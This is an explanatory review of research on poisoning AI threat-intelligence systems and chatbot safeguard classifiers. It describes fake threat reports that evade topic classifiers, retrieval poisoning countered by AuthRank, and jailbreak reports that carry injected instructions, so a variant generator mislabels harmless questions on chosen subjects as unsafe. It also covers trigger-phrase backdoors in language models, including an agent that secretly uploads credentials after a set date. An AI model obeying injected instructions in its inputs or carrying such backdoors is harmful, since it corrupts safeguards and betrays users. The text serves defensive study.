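| ChatGPT-5-mini | 51 | 68 | 74 | 69 |

The study uses "false positive" to mean misleading text accepted as threat information, so the 97 per cent rate does not mean that the classifier accepts 97 per cent of ordinary tweets. The researchers had refined their instructions until the fakes fooled a classifier more than 80 per cent of the time, and three analysts had removed the 1,340 least convincing of the 11,074 fakes generated from tweets. The specialised classifier accepted 9,402 of the remaining fakes, or 85 per cent of the original total.

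The classifiers had to decide what a text was about, not whether it was true. The study shows that a topic filter fails even at that task, but a perfect one would still accept an invented story about a data breach, because the story is about security.

### What the flooding and poisoning tests covered

Flooding and poisoning depend on evasion, because the pipeline discards any text that the classifier rejects. Shafee and colleagues tested evasion on all three classifiers, but tested flooding and poisoning only on the specialised one.

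The flooding experiment used 110,740 paraphrases, ten for each genuine security tweet, and the classifier accepted 88 per cent of them. It also accepted 82 per cent of 23,547 texts made by swapping the names of products, organisations and flaws. Large numbers of fakes could therefore reach the dashboard, but no analysts worked under that load, so the experiment does not show how many real warnings they would have missed.

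To test poisoning, the researchers took the 9,402 fakes that had passed both the analysts and the classifier, labelled them as genuine security texts, and added them to the training data over seven rounds, retraining the classifier each time. They measured the result with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses genuine security texts or accepts irrelevant ones. The score was 0.93 after the first 500 fakes, 0.90 after 4,500, and 0.57 after all 9,402. By then the classifier was missing 5,537 genuine texts, up from 734, and nearly half of the training texts labelled as security-related were fakes.

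The human check is the weak point of this test. The three analysts knew that every text was fake, and the researchers asked them only whether it resembled security writing. The simulation then counted their approval as confirmation of a real threat, although an analyst on duty would also ask whether the threat existed. The results therefore show what happens if thousands of fakes pass validation, but not how likely that is. Shafee and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts' prior knowledge may have biased them. They also describe how flooding could lead to poisoning if paraphrased reports unbalance the training data, but they did not test this.

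### Judging a text by its source

Convincing fakes imitate the wording of real reports, so some researchers look at who published them. Khurana, Mittal and Joshi (2018), in *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems*, considered attackers who invent flaws, misdescribe real ones or deny that they exist. They trained a scoring system on 1,206 Reddit posts that graduate students had labelled as credible or not. It was right 71.5 per cent of the time, accepting 26 per cent of the non-credible posts and rejecting 31 per cent of the credible ones. Older posts and accounts with more approval from other users tended to score higher. An attacker can build up such an account over time, and an urgent warning from a newcomer is likely to score lower.

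*RAGRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method, now called AuthRank, that scores each document in a retrieval system by the support it receives from other documents. The method adapts PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them.

Threat reports often lack formal citations, so AuthRank infers them. A language model compares pairs of documents on similar subjects and rates, from 0 to 1, how far the later one continues the earlier one. That rating becomes the weight of a link from the later document to the earlier. The basic authority score of a document d is then

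α(d) = (1 − β)/n + β × Σ [w(c, d)/W(c)] × α(c).

Here n is the number of documents, and the sum covers every document c that links to d. The weight of that link is w(c, d), and W(c) is the total weight of all links from c. The researchers set β to 0.85, so most of a well-supported document's score comes from the documents that link to it.

Suppose a collection has four documents: an encyclopedia article, two later reports that build only on the article, and a fake that nothing builds on. The fake and the two later reports each score 0.15/4, or 0.0375. The article scores 0.0375 + 0.85 × (0.0375 + 0.0375), or about 0.101, which is 2.7 times the fake's score. The later reports are genuine but score no higher than the fake, because nobody has built on them yet.

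AuthRank gradually lowers the scores of old documents and gives new ones credit for their authors' earlier work. It then rescales all scores to run from 0 to 1. When a question arrives, the system retrieves the most similar chunks, twice as many as it needs, and keeps the half with the highest authority scores. Searching by similarity first prevents an authoritative but irrelevant document from displacing a useful one.

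Jia and colleagues tested the method on MS MARCO, a standard set of questions and documents, with one to five poisoned documents per question. AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10 to 15 per cent in most cases. The dataset has no information about authors or dates, so the two adjustments did not affect this result.

### When every retrieved document is false

The tests on threat intelligence were much smaller. The researchers assembled about 300 excerpts from security companies, news sites and Wikipedia, and wrote five questions about known hacking groups. For each question they planted ten chunks that supported a wrong answer.

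| Question | Correct answer | Planted answer | Best genuine score | Best planted score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cozy Bear's affiliation | Russia | China | 0.92 | 0.31 | Correct |
| What Fancy Bear is | State-sponsored group | Independent firm | 0.89 | 0.29 | Correct |
| Lazarus Group's targets | Finance and cryptocurrency | Education and open-source software | 0.85 | 0.33 | Correct |
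| Scattered Spider's purpose | Crime | Security testing for companies | None retrieved | 0.22 | No answer |
| Meaning of "Scattered Spider" | Criminal group | Desert spider | 0.94 | 0.25 | Correct |

On the fourth question, the similarity search returned only planted chunks. AuthRank only reorders the search results and cannot add documents the search missed. All the scores were low, so the language model declined to answer.

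Declining to answer was better than repeating the lie, and Jia and colleagues count it in the method's favour. But the attacker still kept the analyst from an answer that the collection probably contained, since the fifth question retrieved a blog post identifying Scattered Spider as a criminal group. The Cozy Bear question nearly failed in the same way, because its search found only one genuine article for the model to rely on.

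An attacker is even more likely to succeed with a new threat, because few genuine documents mention it. In a separate test, the researchers simulated an attacker who publishes a blog post declaring a domain harmless, then uses the domain to spread malware. Without AuthRank, the model classified the domain as benign based on that one post. With AuthRank, it replied that it did not know, because the available sources had little authority.

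A truthful first warning about the domain could meet the same response. Jia and colleagues recognise this cost but did not measure how often AuthRank suppresses genuine new reports. Nor is there an obvious score below which a document is suspect. In the domain test, the top-ranked genuine document scored 0.21, slightly less than the best planted chunk about Scattered Spider's purpose. (The two scores are only roughly comparable, because AuthRank rescales them for each collection.)

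All these tests assume that the attacker does not adapt to the scoring. In the four-document example, three more fakes that build only on the first fake would raise its score to 3.55 times the minimum, above the encyclopedia article's 2.7. An attacker might also publish under a respected author's name, or write a fake that a genuine source appears to support. Honest publishers could help the attacker by accident, because AuthRank might count news articles that repeat an invented breach as support for it.

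### Why a well-formed graph may prove little

A defender could instead check whether the knowledge graph extracted from a report resembles that of a real attack. *Coherence by Construction* (Fahim and Hossain, 2026) gives a reason to doubt such checks, though it studies generated training data rather than hostile reports.

Mirage simulates attacks on an imaginary network and records them as STIX graphs. In its main simulation, language models choose the attacker's and defender's moves, and a separate program decides whether each move succeeds. A link enters the graph only after the event it records has happened in the simulation, so the links fit together as the record of a single attack.

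Fahim and Hossain then asked whether a validator, a test that gives each graph a score, could detect this coherence. Suppose the validator reads only certain features, such as the number of links per object, and none of them records coherence. Suppose also that a second generator produces incoherent graphs with exactly the same distribution of those features. The theorem is that the validator's scores will then have the same distribution for both generators, because the score depends on the graph only through those features. No threshold on the score can therefore tell the generators apart.

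Suppose two graphs each describe an attack with one actor, one piece of malware and one victim. If someone swaps the malware between them, both graphs keep the same shape and the same types of object and link, but each now attributes the wrong malware to its actor. A validator that checks only shape and type cannot detect the error.

The experiments gave similar reasons for caution. A classifier perfectly separated both Mirage's graphs and random graphs from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Adding Mirage's graphs to real training data improved a model's predictions of missing links by roughly a tenth, but adding the same quantity of random graphs helped almost as much. Every generator also passed the check for valid STIX, including one that invented an attack technique called "gravitational flux exchange".

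The theorem does not strictly cover the random graphs in these experiments, because it requires an exact match on the features the validator reads. Fahim and Hossain's own statistical comparison found a clear difference between Mirage's graphs and random graphs of the same size. The experiments still show that particular tests can reward incoherent data, but not that every structural test must fail.

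Fahim and Hossain tested no hostile reports, so applying their findings to such reports is an inference. An attacker could copy the structure of a genuine report and change the names, and a check that covers only structure would probably accept the result. A validator that detected coherence would solve only part of the problem, because invented attacks can be coherent, as Mirage's simulated ones are. A defender would need evidence from outside the text, such as the supposed victim's logs, to expose such an invention.

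## Poisoned jailbreak reports and chatbot safeguards

A reported jailbreak is easier to verify than a reported break-in, because the defender can enter the prompt and see whether the chatbot gives help it should refuse. A made-up jailbreak fails this test. But an attacker can submit a working jailbreak with added text that damages a safeguard classifier when the defender later trains it on the report.

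Chatbot developers have good reason to train on such reports quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) pointed out that people had publicly broken even state-of-the-art defences against jailbreaks within hours of release. They proposed that developers accept that some jailbreaks will succeed, watch for new ones, and learn to block each whole type from a handful of examples.

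### From one jailbreak to a retrained classifier

The developer first has to notice a jailbreak. Checking every answer thoroughly in real time would be slow and expensive, so Peng and colleagues assume that some harmful answers reach users and that a slower model or a human reviewer finds them afterwards.

A language model then generates variants of the detected jailbreak, a step the researchers call proliferation. It summarises the jailbreak's strategy and writes new jailbreaks that use the same strategy to ask for other kinds of harmful help. If the original disguised its request as a scene in a thriller, for example, the variants put other requests into similar scenes. The classifier can then learn to recognise the disguise rather than the wording of a single prompt.

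Finally, the developer trains the safeguard classifier on the variants and an equal number of harmless messages. Training can make the classifier stricter or more lenient overall, so the developer then adjusts its threshold until it refuses the same share of harmless messages as before.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on six jailbreak strategies, such as writing a request in code or leading up to it over several turns. They protected three chatbots with Llama Guard 2, a safeguard classifier from Meta, and generated 1,000 variants for each strategy. Given one example of each strategy, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of altered versions that it had not been trained on, such as requests in a different code, by a factor of more than 15.

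The variants caused much of this improvement. When the classifier trained only on copies of the original examples, 12 per cent of attacks still succeeded, averaged over both kinds of test. With 1,000 variants per strategy, about 1.3 per cent did. The researchers also had a language model write text patterns, similar to worm signatures, from the same examples. The patterns worked well against repeats of a known attack but lost more of their effect than the classifier did when the attack changed.

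To measure the effect on harmless use, the researchers tested the retrained systems on WildChat, a collection of real messages to ChatGPT, after filtering out inappropriate content. Every method they tried increased refusals, and retraining the classifier increased them least. This is encouraging, but the classifier had also trained on WildChat messages, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge probably helped. The result is weaker evidence about people whose requests look different, such as biologists or lawyers.

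Variant generation can also go wrong without an attacker. In one case that Peng and colleagues describe, the generator was supposed to write a jailbreak about making a bomb but instead wrote a request for help building an emergency warning device from household items. They say that the generator did not follow its instructions in many cases. A classifier trained on such a variant learns to treat a reasonable question as an attack. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who knew how the system adapted might design attacks to exploit it.

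### What Anthropic and OpenAI deploy

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the company tries to stop people using its Claude models to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Classifiers screen users' messages and the model's answers. More powerful classifiers check for jailbreaks afterwards, contractors watch forums and black markets, and a bounty programme pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for jailbreaks that work on a wide range of dangerous questions. Any of these sources could supply an attack report.

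The company also tested variant generation on about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack an earlier system. Training on variants of the older half of the prompts reduced the success rate of the newer half from 11 to 0.53 per cent. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days.

The new classifier also blocked more harmless questions. On a set of advanced biology questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. These questions are much closer to the blocked subjects than most of what users ask. For comparison, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's system refused 0.38 per cent of production traffic, and presents a replacement with far fewer false positives. Anthropic expected training on more harmless biology examples to reduce the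 new classifier's false positives.

Huang and colleagues describe Rapid Response as already deployed in these safeguards, but Anthropic's report does not say that the deployed classifier was trained with variant generation. It says only that the company "can use" the method, and gives the results of a test.

A more recent case shows how a single report can change a deployed safeguard. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to make Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government then imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access to it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the technique gave attackers no new capability. Anthropic still trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also flags more harmless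 requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how many more.

The Amazon report described a real bypass, but the response to it also hurt ordinary programmers. An attacker could provoke the same overreaction by reporting a genuine jailbreak that closely resembles everyday coding, much as in the earlier example of the phishing page on a platform full of honest shops.

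Two months later, the company made a change in the other direction. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, its written rules on what to allow and block, with advice from outside experts. They then created new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the system then diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to a less capable model. A poisoner has less direct influence over a classifier trained this way, because people write the rules used to create the training examples.

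Outside researchers can now submit suspected cybersecurity jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Anthropic has proposed rating each jailbreak from 0 to 4, based on what it allows an attacker to do and how easily others could find and use it. The rating helps decide how urgently to respond. It does not measure whether the report's text is safe to give to a variant generator, so a poisoned report built around a serious jailbreak would still score highly.

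The company can also find misuse without waiting for anyone to report it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse after it has replied. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the most serious. Zhang and colleagues say these assessments have helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. If flagged conversations went straight into variant generation, anyone with an account could supply an attack report by using the chatbot.

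OpenAI also combines several safeguards and, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), adapts them to each model's capabilities. In a summary of the card, the security company NeuralTrust describes a fast classifier that flags biology and cybersecurity topics and a slower model that examines the flagged content. Other classifiers monitor the internal activity of the model writing the answer and can pause the answer for a further check.

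Outside testers find weaknesses in these safeguards too. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak to $50,000. In earlier work with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, OpenAI repeatedly strengthened its safeguards after the institute's testers probed them, and the testers then tried again. OpenAI also describes internal and external jailbreak testing of the newer GPT-6 Astra, followed by repairs.

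These accounts show that outside reports lead to changes in deployed safeguards at both companies. They do not establish how often a language model turns a report into training data before a person reads it, and the attack in *Rapid Poison* depends on that step.

### How a poisoned report passes validation

Huang and colleagues built and attacked their own copy of the Rapid Response pipeline, not a production system. They used Llama Guard 4, a more recent classifier from Meta, and generated the variants with Google's Gemini models. They began with 900 jailbreaks, 300 from each of three attack methods, and produced 3,000 variants. They then added 3,000 harmless messages from WildChat to the variants. The attacker could alter only some of the 300 jailbreaks from one method, and each altered jailbreak still had to pass a judge model's check.

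The attack works because two models read the same report for different purposes. The judge decides whether the report is a genuine jailbreak, while the generator uses it as a pattern for new examples. The attacker adds instructions meant to affect only the generator, a form of prompt injection. The report still contains a request for harmful help, so the judge accepts it. The generator follows the added instructions and writes harmless questions of the attacker's choice. The pipeline treats everything the generator writes as a jailbreak, so it labels these questions "unsafe".

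Validation did not help detect the poisoned reports. The judge classified 97 per cent of them as harmful, compared with 90 per cent of ordinary jailbreaks produced by the same method. It found that about 88 per cent of the poisoned reports and 89 per cent of the ordinary ones kept their original aim. These answers were mostly correct because the reports contained real jailbreaks, and the judge had no instruction to look for anything else.

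### From 18 reports to 1 per cent of the training set

The pipeline generated 1,000 variants from the 300 jailbreaks that the attacker could alter, so each jailbreak produced three or four. 18 poisoned reports therefore supply at least 54 of the 6,000 training examples (0.9 per cent), and 60 on average (1 per cent).

Huang and colleagues treat this poisoning rate as an upper bound, because the generator does not always follow the added instructions. If it followed them four times out of five, the 18 reports would produce about 48 corrupted examples, and the poisoning rate would be 0.8 per cent.

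Variant generation multiplies honest reports as well as poisoned ones, so the attacker's share of the jailbreak data did not grow. His 18 reports made up 2 per cent of the 900 jailbreaks, and their 60 variants made up 2 per cent of the 3,000. He gained because he needed only 18 reports to produce 60 examples, while the number of harmless messages that might contradict them stayed the same.

According to the paper's impact statement, one input can expand into "hundreds of poisoned training examples". One input produced only three or four in the paper's main experiments, but the larger number is realistic when a developer has seen only one example of a new strategy. In the main test by Peng and colleagues, all 1,000 variants of each strategy were generated from a single example, in a training set of about 12,000. If an attacker had poisoned that example and the generator had followed the attacker's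 instructions every time, one report would have corrupted about 8 per cent of the training set. Neither study tested this case, which matters because new types of jailbreak are the ones developers most want to block quickly.

### Harmless requests that the classifier learned to block

Huang and colleagues first tried to make the classifier block requests written in a particular format. They took exam questions from MMLU, a standard collection covering many subjects, and presented them as plain text, as multiple-choice questions or in one of three formats used by software. They also tested the poisoned classifiers on GPQA, a collection of advanced science questions. The table shows the percentage of harmless questions that each classifier flagged at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent.

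| Format targeted | Same format, MMLU | Same format, GPQA | Most affected other format, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 90.5 | 85.3 | 2.0 |
| Multiple choice | 100 | 100 | 23.2 |
| JSON | 100 | 98.2 | 7.7 |
| HTML | 100 | 100 | 0.3 |
| YAML | 100 | 100 | 0.3 |

Without poisoning, the classifier flagged almost none of these questions. The attacker's planted examples came from MMLU, so the results on GPQA show that the classifier had learned to react to the format rather than to particular questions. The attack on multiple-choice questions also made the classifier flag more than a fifth of plain-text questions, although Huang and colleagues say that the effect hardly spread to other formats. Their claim does hold for the attacks on plain text, HTML and YAML.

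The classifier had learned a shortcut. Training favours any feature that helps separate safe examples from unsafe ones, whether or not the feature relates to harm. Suppose all 60 corrupted examples are multiple-choice questions, but only two of the 3,000 harmless messages are. About 97 per cent of the multiple-choice questions in the training set are then labelled "unsafe", so a classifier that treats the format as dangerous makes fewer training errors than one that ignores it. If 600 of the harmless messages were multiple-choice questions, only 9 per cent of the multiple-choice questions would be labelled "unsafe", and the shortcut would cause more errors than it prevented.

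The same method could make the classifier flag harmless questions about a chosen subject. With 1 per cent of the training set poisoned, the classifier flagged 98 per cent of such questions when the target was professional law, 96 per cent for econometrics, 75 per cent for international law, 73 per cent for machine learning and 47 per cent for high school biology. On average, it flagged 77.8 per cent of harmless questions on targeted subjects and 4.7 per cent on the others.

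Although the second average is low, the attack on econometrics also affected other quantitative subjects, such as machine learning, probably because their questions have a lot in common. The attack on professional law was narrower.

An attacker could also target a single product. When Huang and colleagues targeted ChatGPT, the classifier flagged 98 per cent of harmless questions that mentioned it and 19 per cent of those that mentioned Claude, a competing product. The main text and a chart in the appendix give these figures, but the caption of another chart gives 95 per cent for ChatGPT and less than 12 per cent for other products. The difference does not affect the main finding. The damage to similar products varied a lot with the details of the attack. In one version, the classifier also flagged 70 per cent of questions about Claude, which would make the poisoning much easier to notice.

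The threshold adjustment that Peng and colleagues recommend would probably not reveal this kind of attack. In one set of tests on product names, the poisoned classifiers flagged fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary WildChat messages.

Making the classifier block ordinary requests of every kind was harder. At a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, it flagged 39 to 50 per cent of general user messages across four test sets, compared with 0.8 to 3.2 per cent after clean training. The paper's introduction gives a higher figure of up to 88 per cent at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent. The 39 to 50 per cent range is safer to use because the paper ties it to particular test sets and compares it with results from clean training.

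Even this result required many more poisoned reports. At the same number of variants per report, a 5 per cent poisoning rate takes 90 poisoned reports, or one in ten of all the jailbreaks in the experiment. An attack on this scale would also be easy to notice, since users would complain if a chatbot refused two in five ordinary messages. Huang and colleagues had more success with programming tasks. The classifier flagged every software problem in their test but none of the general WildChat messages.

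In an earlier abstract of their paper, Huang and colleagues claimed that 1 per cent poisoning flipped "nearly all target labels". In the final version, they describe the effect as substantial and in some cases nearly complete, which fits the results better. For instance, more than half of the questions about high school biology, one of the targets, still got through. Poisoned reports also created a backdoor, which raised the false negative rate to as much as 96 per cent on one set of harmful requests.

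### How much depends on prompt injection

Huang and colleagues also targeted product names without giving the generator any instructions. They inserted the name into real jailbreaks and relied on the generator to copy it into the variants. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, the resulting classifiers flagged 9.5 per cent of harmless questions about ChatGPT, 6 per cent about Claude and 8.5 per cent about Gemini.

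These rates are far below the 98 per cent achieved with prompt injection, so most of that attack's damage came from the generator following instructions in a report. Even so, a company would be unlikely to accept a safeguard that refused one in twelve ordinary questions about its product. This version of the attack resembles a spammer filling real spam with ordinary words. The report contains no instructions to the generator, so a defence against prompt injection would not stop it.

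The laboratory pipeline was also simpler than a commercial one. It had one safeguard classifier, which trained on 6,000 examples and read only the user's prompts. Anthropic's classifiers check answers as well, and its staff evaluate a new classifier before deploying it. If a company used 600,000 training examples, an attacker would need 100 times as many corrupted examples to reach the same poisoning rate, although the rate may not determine the damage. The results do not show how many poisoned reports a bounty programme would accept before someone noticed that they were similar.

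### Screening reports and replacing the generator

In one defence that Huang and colleagues tested, another language model inspected each report before variant generation. They gave this screening model 300 clean jailbreaks and examples of seven types of poisoned report. It missed 10.3 per cent of the poisoned reports and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the clean ones. Reports that targeted programming tasks were the hardest to detect, with 24.1 per cent missed.

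At the average rate, about two of 18 poisoned reports would get through. An attacker who wanted 18 to get through would have to submit about 175, or about 75 of the hardest type to detect. That would take more work and give the developer more chances to spot a pattern. Huang and colleagues measured the screening model's errors but not the damage that the few surviving reports would do to the classifier.

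A developer also has to decide what to do with a report that the screening model flags. Throwing it away would keep the attacker's instructions out of the pipeline, but the classifier would not learn to block the real jailbreak in the report. An attacker could even add obvious instructions to a jailbreak so that an automated system rejected the report and left the jailbreak working. Removing only the added text would avoid this problem, but the screening model was bad at this. It deleted everything in 35 per cent of the poisoned reports it caught and left traces of the attacker's additions in 56 per cent. A person could extract the jailbreak by hand, but this would lose some of the speed that makes the method useful.

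Huang and colleagues got better results by replacing the generator with Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to resist prompt injection. When they repeated the attack on professional law, the model ignored the attacker's instructions, and the false positive rate on legal questions fell from 98 per cent to zero.

The researchers worry that a generator specialised in this way might write less useful variants, but they did not compare its variants with those of the standard models. Peng and colleagues' work gives some reason for optimism. They obtained their main results with an ordinary Llama model of the same size, and the most capable generator they tried led to about 40 per cent fewer successful attacks than the least capable one, a modest difference compared with the benefit of having variants at all.

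Huang and colleagues argue that both defences would do worse against an attacker who adapted to them. Their attacks used fixed, handwritten instructions, while other researchers have defeated SecAlign and several detectors by adjusting their attacks. Huang and colleagues also expect automated methods to find instructions that work on any generator. The rate might therefore not stay at zero, but they did not run an adaptive attack on this pipeline. An attacker could practise on a public model such as SecAlign. If the company used a private generator, the attacker would have to judge progress from changes in the chatbot's refusals, which might appear days later and have other causes.

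Huang and colleagues also suggest checking the generator's examples, although they did not test this. The check could catch corrupted examples however the attacker produced them, because a harmless question about contract law does not look like a jailbreak. It could also catch mistakes that no attacker caused, such as the request about an emergency warning device. But a good jailbreak often looks harmless too. The judge in the study failed to recognise one in ten ordinary jailbreaks as harmful. A developer who discarded every example the judge labelled harmless would lose some of the best-disguised attacks, which are the most important ones for training the classifier.

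## How many false reports are enough

Results on poisoning attacks are hard to compare because some researchers give the attacker's share of the training set and others give the number of corrupted examples. An attacker cares more about how many reports he has to file, which can be far fewer than the number of corrupted examples if the defender generates variants of each report.

These measures rise and fall together while the training set stays the same size, but they diverge as honest data accumulate. Suppose an attacker files 10 reports and the defender generates 10 variants of each, so that 100 corrupted examples make up 1 per cent of a training set of 10,000. The table shows what the same damage would require a few years later, when the training set has grown to a million examples.

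| If the damage depends on | Corrupted examples | Reports, at 10 variants each | Reports, at 100 variants each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1 per cent share | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A count of 100 | 100 | 10 | 1 |

The hundredfold growth in reports means an attacker needs a hundred times as many false ones if success depends on their share of the total. If success depends on their number, the growth has not helped the defender, and a more productive variant generator has made the attack easier. The best-known mathematical limit concerns the share, while recent experiments on language models suggest that the number matters.

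### What 1 per cent corruption allows

In 1993, Kearns and Li published a limit on learning from data that an attacker has partly corrupted, and Diochnos (2026) gives a short proof in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. No learner can guarantee an error (the share of future items it misclassifies) below ε if the corrupted share of its data is ε/(1 + ε) or more. A learner that must keep its error below 1 per cent, for example, needs a corrupted share below 0.99 per cent. Equivalently, if a share η of the data is corrupt, no learner can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η), which is about 1.01 per cent when 1 per cent of the data is corrupt.

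To illustrate the proof, suppose a training set has 9,900 honest examples and 100 corrupted ones. Traffic consists of a common message known to be harmless and a rare message, 1.01 per cent of the total, that could be harmless or malicious. The honest examples include about 100 copies of the rare message with the right label. The attacker makes all 100 corrupted examples copies of the same message with the wrong label. The training set then has about 100 labels each way, whichever label is correct, so the learner can only guess. If it guesses wrong, it misclassifies every copy of the rare message. More data would not help if the same share were corrupted, because a training set ten times as large would contain about 1,000 labels each way.

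This worst-case limit applies to a learner that has to succeed on any mix of traffic, so a particular filter may do better on the traffic it receives. The attacker knows the right answer and can change both the item and its label, whereas the 2008 limits on signature learners hold even when every label is correct. But the attacker cannot choose which honest examples to replace, because his opportunities to tamper arise at random. Diochnos reserves the word "poisoning" for a stronger attacker, who has a fixed budget and chooses his targets. Someone who only files reports adds examples without removing any, which is closer to random tampering.

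The proof also requires false labels in both directions. If attackers can only get items falsely labelled "malicious", and every "harmless" label is correct, a single "harmless" label would show that the rare message is harmless. Ordinary training does not use this rule, however, and gives 100 "malicious" labels the same weight as 100 "harmless" ones.

Random labelling errors do much less harm because the most accurate rule still fits the labels best, although the learner needs more data to identify it. If each label is wrong with probability η, a rule with true error R will disagree with a share η + R(1 − 2η) of the labels. At 20 per cent noise, a perfect rule disagrees with 20 per cent of the labels and a rule with 5 per cent error disagrees with 23 per cent. In Diochnos's analysis, the amount of data that suffices grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², to about 2.8 times the noise-free amount at 20 per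 cent noise and 100 times at 45 per cent.

The learner needs no more data than this even if an attacker decides which of the randomly selected labels to flip. The attacker in Kearns and Li's proof does more damage because he can also choose the item, as outsiders can in a reporting system.

A learner can come close to the limit. According to *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026), a learner that picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels has an error of about η/(1 − η). One that randomises its answers can halve this, to about 0.51 per cent at 1 per cent corruption. In the example, it would toss a coin for each rare message and get about half of them right.

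But finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take an impractical amount of computing. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes a fast general method, also from Kearns and Li, that tolerates corruption in roughly log(s)/s of the examples, where s is the number of examples the learner would need without corruption. If s is 10,000, that is about 0.09 per cent, ignoring constants.

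### A good average can hide a blocked group

If legal questions make up 1 per cent of a chatbot's harmless traffic, a safeguard that starts to block 98 per cent of them adds only 0.98 percentage points to its overall false positive rate. A learner could therefore meet the best guarantee available at 1 per cent corruption and still block almost every legal question. Kearns and Li's proof relies on the same weakness, because the attacker uses all his examples on one rare message.

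*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) studies attacks on such groups. The attacker can add training examples but cannot see the real training data or change the items that the finished model will judge. He collects similar data, picks out a group by a known attribute or by clustering items that a model represents in similar ways, and adds mislabelled examples from that group.

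Adding 126 examples to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, produced an error rate of 74 per cent on one group and left accuracy on everything else about the same. Adding 29 examples to a collection of face photographs increased the error on one group by 50 per cent. These figures describe particular groups, so they show how severe an attack can be rather than what a typical one achieves. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that vulnerability differs widely between groups, even against the strongest known attacks.

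Jagielski and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, models that make local decisions are inherently vulnerable. One such model classifies an item by a vote among the most similar training examples. If the attacker's examples outnumber the honest ones in that group, they decide the vote, however many honest examples there are elsewhere.

In this kind of attack, as with the multiple-choice questions in the chatbot experiment, the attacker's share of the group's examples therefore matters more than his share of the whole training set. If he supplied 60 of the 100 legal questions, adding a million ordinary messages would cut his share of the training set to below 0.01 per cent, but he would still have supplied 60 per cent of the legal questions.

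### Backdoors that need a nearly constant count

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether more clean data dilutes a backdoor. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models, three for each combination.

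The attack worked on models of every size tested with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's standard training set but only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The result also held when the researchers trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of data, which suggests that the larger models' extra parameters were not simply offsetting the dilution.

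Gibberish is easy to teach and measure, but most attackers want something else, so Souly and colleagues also taught a model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. They did this by fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a chatbot model from Meta. Whether the attack worked again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

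They also taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German. Across the same range of training set sizes, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80 per cent of the time. The formula they fitted to these results implies that training on 100 times as much data raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success by only about a sixth, although they warn that other formulas would fit too.

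The number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant only with respect to the amount of data. It also depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model. With 1,000 training examples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed to exceed 80 per cent success from 20 to 90.

Model size also matters. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, of which up to 2 per cent were harmful. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, though one family, Google's Gemma 2, probably showed the opposite trend. Because every training set was the same size, the share and number of harmful examples rose together, and the study cannot separate their effects. The results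 suggest that a developer who moves to a larger model should not expect the same poisoned data to do less damage.

Two studies from 2026 tested more complicated behaviour, which took many more examples to teach. In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker publishes a fine-tuned AI agent that secretly uploads the user's credentials once the system date reaches a chosen year. Across 161 training runs, none with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the backdoor, and it became common from about 1,000. The poisoned examples' share of the training data showed no steady relationship with the attack's success.

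But the share of poisoned examples did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, the backdoor activated on at most 2 per cent of requests without the trigger in 31 of 36 models. When they did outnumber the clean ones, this was true of only 7 of 27 models. The number of clean examples also ranged only from 795 to 3,181, so these results are weaker evidence about large training sets than Souly and colleagues' results.

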